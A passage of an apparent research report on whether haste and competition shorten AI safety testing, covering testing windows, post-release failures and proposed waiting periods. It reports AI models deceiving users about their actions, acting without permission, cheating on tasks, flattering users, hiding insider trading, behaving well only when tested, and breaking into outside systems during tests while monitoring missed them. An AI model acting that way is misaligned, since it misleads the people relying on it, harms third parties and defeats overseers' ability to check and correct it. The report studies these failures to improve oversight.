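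OpenAI said that this kind of government approval shouldn't become the long-term default. But the preview had some value for testing. OpenAI said it would continue to test the model during that time. METR published its evaluation on the day the preview began, so people outside the company could read about the model's cheating 13 days before everyone could use the model. METR's reports on most of the other models it has tested came out on launch day or later.

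Companies have since announced their own delays. OpenAI announced one for GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic announced another two months later, reportedly of at least six weeks. Six weeks is about two-thirds of Anthropic's usual gap between major models and twice as long as METR worked on GPT-5. The delay would add substantial time if Anthropic spent it on testing or shared it with outside evaluators.

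### The dispute over British testers

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost early access to several American models, for reasons that seem to have little to do with haste. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5.

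A security incident may help explain the change. The institute had recently reported that AI models took 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case a model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off some safeguards, and it found no real-world harm. Anthropic blamed failures in the security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some of its outside hacking evaluations.

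Anthropic hasn't said that this is why the institute missed testing Mythos 5.1. The company says it let at least one other outside partner test the model, so it hadn't stopped outside testing altogether.

On 22 September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

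The administration soon withdrew its request, according to an 11 October *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute early access, though the report doesn't establish how much time it will get.

### How much of this is due to competition?

Competition probably explains much of the increase in release frequency. Sources told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI wanted to speed up its releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is direct testimony about the company's motives, which most other evidence on release races lacks. But the sources were anonymous, and companies might release more often even without close rivals because they can improve their models faster.

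It's unclear how far competition explains the short testing windows. The GPT-4o case shows that a launch date can shorten testing, but the *Washington Post*'s sources said only that OpenAI's leaders had set the date, not that they were responding to a rival. METR's testing windows also grew between late 2024 and August 2025, when OpenAI was releasing models quickly and faced plenty of competition. If competition were the main influence on the length of outside testing, those windows would probably have shrunk.

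Automation probably explains some of the change, and METR's quick second round on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes OpenAI's argument more believable. But automation would have helped little with the new experiments that Apollo needed for Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* also raises the worry that Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to evaluate Claude, with little human supervision. Tests that need less human work may be less trustworthy.

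Smaller updates are a good explanation for shorter testing in some cases but not in others. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement, so a shorter evaluation was reasonable. But Anthropic described some of Opus 4.6's improvements as substantial. The model's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule out a dangerous ability to do AI research on its own, so the company relied on staff impressions and an employee survey instead. That was a reason to give outside evaluators more time than they had for Opus 4.5, but the UK institute got less.

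Fable 5 was also more than a minor update. It completed 16.1 per cent of the projects in a test based on real remote work, about double the score of the next-best model. Nobody has established how much time outside evaluators had to test it.

Testing during training may be the most important qualification. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 while training the model, and used the highest score from any version in its assessment of dangerous abilities. The last few days before launch were only the end of that process. A table showing how long outside evaluators had to test a model omits nearly all of this work, so it could make a company look hasty when it had been testing for months.

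This defence works better for testing by the company's own staff than for testing by outsiders, who depend on the company to share early versions. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers because access is voluntary, and that this leads to short testing windows. On his account, competition is only one obstacle. A company can also limit outsiders' time because it worries about leaks, doesn't want to use staff time supporting them, or sees little benefit in an early independent assessment.

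A company could often give outsiders more time to test a model without delaying its launch. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If outside evaluators had received that version then, they would have had twice as long as METR spent evaluating GPT-5. They would have had to repeat some tests as the model changed, and Anthropic would have had to trust them with a very capable model that still lacked its final safeguards.

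## Can failures of AI models be traced to haste?

Shorter testing makes AI models more dangerous only if it misses faults that longer testing would have caught. The best place to look for such faults is in the companies' accounts of failures after release. For each failure, we can ask whether the company was under pressure to release, whether it cut any tests, whether more time would have revealed the fault, and what else might explain the failure.

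| Case | Pressure | Tests cut? | Would more time have found the fault? | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | To compete with ChatGPT | No record | Probably | Microsoft didn't expect such long chats |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | No record | Weak testing, for unknown reasons | Probably | A correction went too far |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | To increase use | No record | Testers had already noticed something | OpenAI trusted users' ratings over its testers |
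| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Long hours for staff | No record | Probably | xAI wanted a less "politically correct" chatbot |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | To increase use | No record | Staff had already warned of it | xAI chose looser limits |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | No record | No record | Only with different tests | The tests were too narrow |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | To catch up with Google (disputed) | No record | No serious failure known | |

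"No record" means that the companies' accounts and the press reports discussed here don't settle the question. The last two rows are included to avoid choosing only cases that fit the theory. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse even after weeks of testing, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 quickly with no publicly known serious failure.

None of these accounts identifies a test that would have caught the fault but was dropped for lack of time. Of these cases, Bing comes closest to a failure caused by haste.

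### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recall in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, in long conversations, the chatbot made threatening comments and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, an account of the first week, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft hadn't fully expected people to use the chatbot for entertainment, but some talked to it for two hours. The company soon limited each conversation to six turns.

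The pressure is fairly well documented. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* story reporting that OpenAI, which supplied the model, warned Microsoft to slow down. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers, and some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. The anonymous sources may have wanted to blame Microsoft, but users did then get the kind of answers OpenAI had warned about.

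More time would probably have helped, though perhaps not by allowing more testing. A tester could have reached the fifteenth question in an afternoon, if anyone had thought to try a conversation that long. OpenAI had warned partly that the model, an early version of GPT-4, needed more training.

Microsoft did test the chatbot before release, using what it called "state-of-the-art methods" to identify, measure and reduce possible harms (Microsoft, 2023). It also argued that a company can't perfect this kind of product in the laboratory, and it began with a limited preview, which revealed the fault within a week. That is a reasonable defence of an early release when the likely harm is a few disturbing conversations, but a poor one for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

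### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini chatbot began creating pictures of people in February 2024. Google switched the feature off three weeks later, after users had received pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The company had adjusted the feature to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

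Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). This is the plainest admission of weak testing in any of these cases, but it doesn't explain why the testing was weak. Google was competing with OpenAI, so its staff may have been in a hurry. They may also have been watching for the opposite fault, a picture generator that shows only one kind of person.

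Anyone could have found the problem in a minute by asking for a picture of a pope or a medieval Viking, but someone had to think of trying that. The same was true of the shop that charged for delivery on an order of exactly £50. More days of testing make it more likely that someone will think of the right case, but don't guarantee it.

The stock market's reaction also suggests an oversight rather than a calculated risk. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $90 billion in market value as investors sold its shares. Share prices can recover, so this isn't the true cost of the fault, but a company with that much to lose is unlikely to have deliberately skipped a one-minute check to save time.

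Brin said soon afterwards that Gemini should be at least 80 per cent better on the test cases Google had covered. That is encouraging, but the original problems came from cases nobody had covered.

### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, encouraged impulsive decisions, and reinforced their anger and doubts. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring an earlier version the next day.

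OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the tests. The company had checked the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version so that the company can compare their reactions with other people's, users seemed to like the update.
- Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong. They hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.
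- No test required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems.

OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call". One cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

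A longer A/B test could have made the decision worse, because people liked being flattered and another month of ratings might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. A milder version of the same problem had appeared in Bing's first week, when 71 per cent of users gave its answers a thumbs-up while some conversations were going badly wrong.

More time might also have let OpenAI finish its tests for sycophancy, which might well have caught the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the company was already working on such tests. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But OpenAI's managers already had a warning, and they gave more weight to the numbers. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had told colleagues that the update felt wrong, and had set up a channel on the company's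 messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

Those numbers included how often people came back. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, four employees said that users of the chosen version were more likely to return daily, a measure that had become important to the company. Competition for users could therefore have contributed to the failure by changing what OpenAI counted as a good result, even if it didn't shorten the schedule.

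Restoring the earlier version didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the restored version, from March, was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't all be blamed on an update that lasted a few days. They are a reason to also look at harms that develop slowly, which quickly reversing an update doesn't undo.

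### Two failures at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The Grok team blamed a code change, made late on 7 July, that accidentally restored old instructions. The change was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

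xAI experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions to find the harmful ones. According to the company's results, quoted in Willison (2025), one of the lines responsible told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful post could get a hateful reply. Microsoft had described the same tendency in Bing's chatbot more than two years earlier.

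A short trial with hostile posts would probably have revealed the fault, but haste isn't the only possible reason there wasn't one, or even the most obvious. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The accidental and deliberate changes came a few days apart, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

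There is evidence of pressure at xAI around that time. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer, and that people regularly worked nights and weekends. They do not connect these hours with the July change.

The second failure began in December 2025, when xAI built Grok's image editor into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that when people tricked Grok, the company fixed the bug immediately. On 14 January xAI said it had added measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing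 (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

More testing would probably have added little, because X's safety teams had already warned managers repeatedly that the company's AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked with the image generator estimated that it had carried out about 90 per cent of requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025. A June post about the problem had more than 27 million views.

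Siddiqui and colleagues describe xAI as trying hard to gain users, and Musk had promoted a new measure of how many seconds people spent talking to Grok. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people, compared with dozens at some rivals. The company probably had too few staff to prevent harm, but it had also decided to allow more sexual material than its competitors did.

The scandal may have helped Grok commercially at first. Its average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72 per cent higher than in the same part of December. The release formula assumes that a defect that reaches users always costs the developer more than an early fix. That could still prove true here, since authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, but the cost came after the initial attention.

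### A slow failure and a fast success

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the programming assistant worse in March and April 2026. These failures affected quality rather than safety, but they are useful to study because Anthropic explained in detail how they got past its checks.

In one case, Anthropic added an instruction to keep Claude's answers short. The company tested it for several weeks, saw no decline in the tests it ran, and released it on 16 April. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Running the original tests for several more weeks would probably not have revealed the problem, but running the test that showed the drop once before release might have.

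Another change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed it 15 days after release.

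Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Better tools might therefore have helped more than extra time. Someone may still have been in a hurry, as Anthropic released the instruction about short answers alongside a new model, but the testing wasn't obviously brief.

GPT-5.2 is the opposite case. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Google had recently launched Gemini 3 Pro, and Altman had declared a "code red", moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT. A press report before the launch said OpenAI had brought the release forward because of competitors. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, some employees wanted to postpone the release and improve the model further.

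OpenAI disagreed. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for releasing the model that week, and that the company had worked on it for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it existed before the code red. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can work on a model for months and still bring its release forward by a week or two.

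Altman admitted in January 2026 that OpenAI had got GPT-5.2's writing wrong because it had concentrated on technical abilities (Futurism's *Regression to Mean*). But nobody seems to have traced a serious safety failure to the model's quick release. This is only weak evidence that the release was safe, since people used the flattering March version of GPT-4o for weeks before OpenAI acknowledged the problem.

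Release dates also can't prevent failures that happen during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach that Axios reported.

### Why AI models have no defect rate

Seven cases can show that a failure has several possible causes, but not how much haste adds to the risk. To measure that, we would need to compare a rate, such as serious faults per release, between rushed and unhurried releases, and nobody has such a rate.

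The first obstacle is the lack of an agreed list of defects. Most large AI companies would treat a sexualised picture of a real person as a failure, but xAI's limits were looser. Even after its January announcement, Americans could make such pictures in the separate Grok app. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so the company could recognise it as a fault, but a count of defects based on its required tests would have missed it.

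Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, have the same difficulty. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that three of the incidents it discusses might not count, depending on the definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used two databases that define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up gradually, such as the effect of a chatbot flattering a lonely person for six months.

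Databases also miss most of the incidents that do fit. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages before an incident enters a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fall within its scope.

Small differences at each stage multiply. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a shocking remark by a famous chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six stages, and a quieter failure has a 50 per cent chance. The remark would enter the database about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), and the quieter failure less than 2 per cent of the time. If better testing prevented half the quiet failures, the database would hardly change.

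The AI Incident Database, one of the best known of its kind, relies mainly on press reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost all from articles in English. The paper warns that such data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents happen.

Trends are no easier to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing errors. People report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, but as AI becomes routine, a failure that would once have made the news may go unreported. According to the paper, the second error is probably much larger, but nobody has measured either well enough to correct for it. Companies' own reports have another bias, because a company that invests more in looking for misuse will find more of it.

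Incident counts also rise with use. In an invented example, one model has 100 million users and 20 reported incidents, and its successor has 400 million users and 40 incidents. The number of reports doubled, even though the risk per user may have halved.

Ranking companies by their number of incidents is nearly useless for judging their testing. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. But OpenAI also had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025 and gets heavy press coverage. The study warns that its data overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

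Even with a perfect count of failures, researchers would need matching information about testing to trace them to haste. Companies seldom publish how long they tested a model, even in their accounts of these failures. Google's and OpenAI's post-mortems don't give the length of testing before release, and Anthropic's gives it for only one of its three changes, as "multiple weeks".

Models that recognise tests make the comparison harder still. Suppose a model has 20 serious flaws and testers find 80 per cent of them, so four escape. The next model also has 20, but it hides half of them by behaving well during tests. Testers find 80 per cent of the other ten, so 12 escape. The number of escaped flaws has tripled even though testing time stayed the same. If the schedule had also got shorter, a researcher who saw only testing times and failures could easily blame haste.

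High scores can mislead in a similar way. Amin Karbasi of the network equipment maker Cisco told Axios that when every model scores 95 per cent on a test, the companies may be training their models on it.

Finally, outsiders can't know when a company would have released a model without rivals. OpenAI and the press still disagree about GPT-5.2's release date, but agree that Google's model had alarmed OpenAI. Without OpenAI's earlier plans, we can't tell whether competition shortened the schedule by two weeks or not at all.

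### The records a study would need

Researchers could learn much more if companies kept a few records and let independent people examine them, in confidence if necessary:

- Every planned release date for a model or update, with the date of each change and the reason staff gave at the time.
- The tests planned at the start, the working hours and computing power set aside for each, and which ones the company finished, shortened or dropped.
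- Every serious fault, how and when someone found it, and whether that was before or after release.
- Warnings from staff or outside evaluators, who received them, and what they decided.
- The number of people using each version, and how much they used it.

The record of faults should include models that were never released. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but cancelled it because it had got worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission. An incident database would not include this case, although tests found serious faults and the company acted on them.

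With these records, the most direct study would be to run the dropped tests after release. If a company skipped 30 tests to meet a date and independent testers later found serious faults with two of them, we would know which faults the company had missed by skipping tests. The testers would need the exact version that was released, so the company would have to keep old versions available. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its faulty code to newer reviewers.

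Major releases alone would provide too few cases. Suppose 10 per cent of unhurried releases and 20 per cent of rushed ones led to a serious failure. A study would need about 200 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At one major model every nine weeks, a single company would take almost 70 years to release 400. Researchers would do better to compare individual tests, or the much more frequent small updates, which can also go badly wrong. OpenAI didn't announce the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

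Comparisons of fast companies with slow ones would still have to account for difficult models being both late and faulty. Delays imposed from outside would help, such as the 13 days when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request. A list of the faults OpenAI found during those days, showing which ones it would otherwise have released, would be better evidence than another such comparison.

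Incident databases would also be more useful with common definitions and regular checks. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends audits for misreported and wrongly classified incidents. Some companies may prefer to report failures privately, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* says that MITRE, an American nonprofit, was developing a confidential database. Confidential reports could include faults that never reach the press, but researchers would also need to see how much testing came before those faults.

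## What do the findings predict for AI safety testing, and which safeguards follow?

AI companies don't publish the records that would show how haste affects their tests, but the studies of software, scientific races and drug review suggest what those records might contain. These studies lead to five predictions about AI. Since findings from other fields may not hold for AI, each prediction needs an observation that would prove it wrong.

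### Open-ended tests go first

An AI developer short of time will probably drop open-ended tests before routine ones. In an open-ended test, people look for problems that nobody has described yet, for example by spending a week trying to get a model to deceive them in new ways. In a routine test, a computer gives the model a fixed set of tasks and marks the answers.

Hurried software teams tend to skip work that needs people's attention, such as code reviews. The two best-documented cases in AI fit this pattern. METR repeated its automated tasks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within days but read only a limited sample of the model's reasoning, and Apollo didn't develop the new experiments it needed for Opus 4.6. Firefox's makers, however, cut back their regression tests, which are routine, so people may just cut whatever takes them the most time.

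A test report can hide this kind of cut. Suppose a developer plans 200 automated tests, which take two days in total, and five open-ended investigations, each of which takes a separate team 15 working days. If only five working days remain before launch, the developer can finish all the automated tests but none of the investigations, and still report that it completed 98 per cent of its 205 tests.

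The prediction may weaken as developers automate more of the exploration, as OpenAI did when it searched automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. It would fail if developers' records showed that they cut automated testing by as large a share as open-ended testing when a launch was brought forward.

If it holds, evaluators should start open-ended work while the model is still in training. For a new test that takes a week each to design, debug and rerun, they need the final version only for the rerun.

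### Small cuts do little harm and deep cuts do a lot

Moderate urgency should do little harm, but extreme schedule compression should do a lot. The software projects give this only weak support, because their U-shaped curves describe time and labour rather than defects. Better support comes from the curve showing how many defects testing finds over time. In the example with 20 defects, cutting 15 days from a six-month testing period leaves 0.2 more defects in the product. Cutting 15 days from a one-month period leaves 3.8 more, about 20 times as many.

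Most of the published testing windows for AI models are shorter than a month, so even a small cut may do serious harm to testing. Set-up time increases the harm. If evaluators need five days to get their tests working, cutting a 20-day window by a quarter reduces their useful time from 15 days to ten, a loss of a third. Cutting a ten-day window by a quarter reduces it from five days to two and a half, a loss of half.

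Researchers could test this prediction by giving equally staffed teams the same model for five, ten, 20 or 40 days and counting the serious faults each team finds. The prediction would be wrong if cutting the time from 40 days to 20 made teams miss as many additional faults per day cut as reducing it from ten days to five.

This prediction supports setting a minimum testing time. A minimum affects only the most rushed releases, so it is much less disruptive than slowing down every release.

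### Bad news stays hidden when only one company would be late

In Austin's model of shortcuts, people hide a delay when they expect everyone else to be on time. By the same logic, AI companies would be less willing to announce that a model has failed its tests when a rival is about to launch. The delays that OpenAI and then Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 fit this pattern, but two cases can't establish it.

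Companies may also benefit from openness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that competition can spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

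The prediction would be wrong if companies disclosed the same share of their failed tests just after a rival's launch as just after a rival's delay. Outsiders can't check this from announcements alone, because they don't see the failures that companies didn't disclose.

One remedy is a waiting period that applies to every company, so that none can launch sooner by cutting tests. Another is to protect people who report bad news. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers and for published policies on how a company decides to build and use a more powerful model.

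### The most prized models are the most rushed

Biologists worked most hastily on the most promising proteins, because rivals were most likely to be studying those. AI companies might likewise hurry most with the models they expect to gain most from.

Public releases so far give some evidence against this. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was so capable, although its own staff were already using it. If a model is valuable mainly because it speeds up research, the company will hurry to use it internally but can wait to release it to the public. The prediction may therefore hold for internal deployment even if it fails for public release.

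Researchers could test this prediction by asking staff, before testing begins, how much they expect the company to gain from each model. They could then compare models by the share of planned tests the company finished before first using each one, and by the share it finished before release. The share matters more than the number because a more capable model needs more tests. The prediction would be wrong if the company finished as large a share of the tests for the models it expected to gain most from as for the others.

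The matching safeguard is to base testing time on how much more capable a model is than the last one. The European code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models already does something like this, because it saves outside evaluators' time for bigger changes.

### Decisions bunch up before a date, and are worse there

Drug approvals clustered just before legal deadlines and before holidays, and the drugs approved at those times later had more safety problems. The equivalent in AI would be a cluster of safety sign-offs in the last few days before a model's announced launch.

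An AI company can usually move its own launch date, whereas the FDA's reviewers could not move their deadlines. But OpenAI's staff had a launch party coming up when they tested GPT-4o, a source of pressure that the FDA's reviewers didn't have.

The prediction would be wrong if these decisions were spread evenly over the weeks before launch, or if late decisions led to no more faults than early ones. Evaluators may take longer to decide on doubtful models even when nobody is in a hurry, a problem the drug researchers couldn't fully solve. AI evaluators could reduce it by recording at the start how likely they think the model is to fail.

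If late decisions turn out to be worse, companies should announce a launch date only after deciding that the model is safe. They should also reserve the last week of the schedule for interpreting results, which OpenAI's advisory group lacked time to do for GPT-4o.

### Some releases can't be undone

A software company can fix many defects after release by sending out a patch, but people who install the software themselves may ignore the patch for years. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can change or suspend it for all users at once, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5.

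This changes when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People can copy the weights and keep using them whatever the developer does later. Suppose a flaw causes £1,000 of harm a day. If the developer runs the model itself and fixes the flaw after 15 days, the harm is £15,000. If people keep using a flawed downloaded copy for three years, the harm is about £1.1 million, 73 times as much.

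Under the release formula, if an escaped defect costs 73 times as much, the length of testing that minimizes total cost rises by (ln 73)/*b*, or about 215 days with *b* = 0.02, as in the earlier example. This assumes that the developer pays for the harm and that people don't switch to a newer model, and both assumptions are generous. Still, it suggests that a testing time suitable for a hosted model could be much too short for one with published weights.

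A developer can also lose control of weights it meant to keep. METR points out that merely storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft.

### Harm can begin before release

The five predictions mostly concern tests before a launch, but some of the worst known incidents happened earlier. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during Anthropic's own tests, while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. OpenAI had also deliberately left safeguards off in the test where its models broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

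Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models. A model could pass every test with its safeguards on and then do damage inside the company when it runs without them.

Longer testing can therefore increase the danger if the test itself is insecure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as on the model.

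Delaying public release does nothing about this if staff keep using the model. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal deployment. One of its examples was Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months.

### AI agents don't tire, but they can still cut corners

AI agents now do much of the work that tired programmers used to do. paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, quotes Guillermo Rauch of Vercel, which hosts websites, as saying that agents trigger more than half of the roughly six million deployments the company handles each day, compared with under 3 per cent six months earlier. (Many of these are previews rather than live changes.)

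The team in van Oorschot's simulation needed 40 days to recover from overtime. Agents need no such recovery, but the people checking their work still have limited time. Suppose ten reviewers can each read 20 changes a day. If agents raise output from 200 to 400 changes a day, the reviewers must either leave half the changes unread or spend half as long on each. By Nan's formula, that is a pressure of 0.5 on the reviewers, although the agents are under no strain.

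Industry figures show signs of this. paddo cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which changes accepted without review rose by 31.3 per cent. In a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94 per cent rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, yet 78 per cent reported more incidents that they could trace to AI-written code. Both companies sell tools to software teams, and neither matched particular reviews with later failures, so the figures don't establish that skipped reviews caused the incidents.

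Agents may also take shortcuts. For a British summit on AI safety, Apollo Research (2024) built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure to make money strategically deceived its user. Playing a stock trader, it used inside information and then hid this from its manager. This is weak evidence about how current agents react to deadlines, because the pressure was not about time and the model is several generations old.

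METR saw more recent cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't trace it to a time limit. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks with generous, tight and impossible time limits, and count the shortcuts they hid. In half of the runs, agents would lose no reward for reporting that they couldn't finish. If Austin's reasoning applies to agents, they should hide fewer shortcuts in those runs.

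Agents can also do much more testing per day. A developer can run a hundred copies of a testing agent at once, but the copies may all miss the same defects. The crowds of student testers did well partly because different people noticed different defects.

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, has also become faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years.

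Proving a program correct requires a precise statement of what it should do. Nobody can yet write such a statement for "this model won't help anyone make a weapon", so proofs can't replace most safety evaluations. They could be more useful for the software around a model, such as the barriers meant to keep it inside a test.

### How much time do current rules and proposals give?

The European code's 20 business days, about four calendar weeks, are longer than any of METR's published windows from 2024 and 2025. But a company in a hurry has a reason to judge its new model "similarly safe", because it can then skip the outside evaluators.

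In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) examines the framework. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could give testers three days and still comply. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials wouldn't say how the framework works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much testing time it provides.

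*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 company safety policies and finds that nine specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models. But a company that promises only to test before deployment could keep that promise with one day of testing.

Several newer proposals would make companies wait before using a model internally. Amodei suggests a law barring companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) would also require the model to have been public for at least 90 days before its developer uses it to build a successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes the strictest limit on internal use, allowing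 only safety testing until the wait is over.

| Rule or proposal | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European code | At least 20 business days | Time for most evaluations |
| US framework | Up to 30 days | Government access before release |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Wait before using the model to improve future models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | The same, for all frontier companies |
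| annawang's proposal | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Wait before any internal use except safety testing |
| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days of public use | Wait before using the model to build its successor |

A compulsory wait before release would remove the incentive to stop testing early, but only if the wait is longer than the company would have tested anyway. In the earlier example, a company that loses £2,000 for each day of delay tests for 35 days and leaves ten defects. If a rule forbids release before day 60, the company gains nothing by stopping sooner, and testing until then leaves six defects. A 14-day rule would change nothing, because the company already tests for 35 days.

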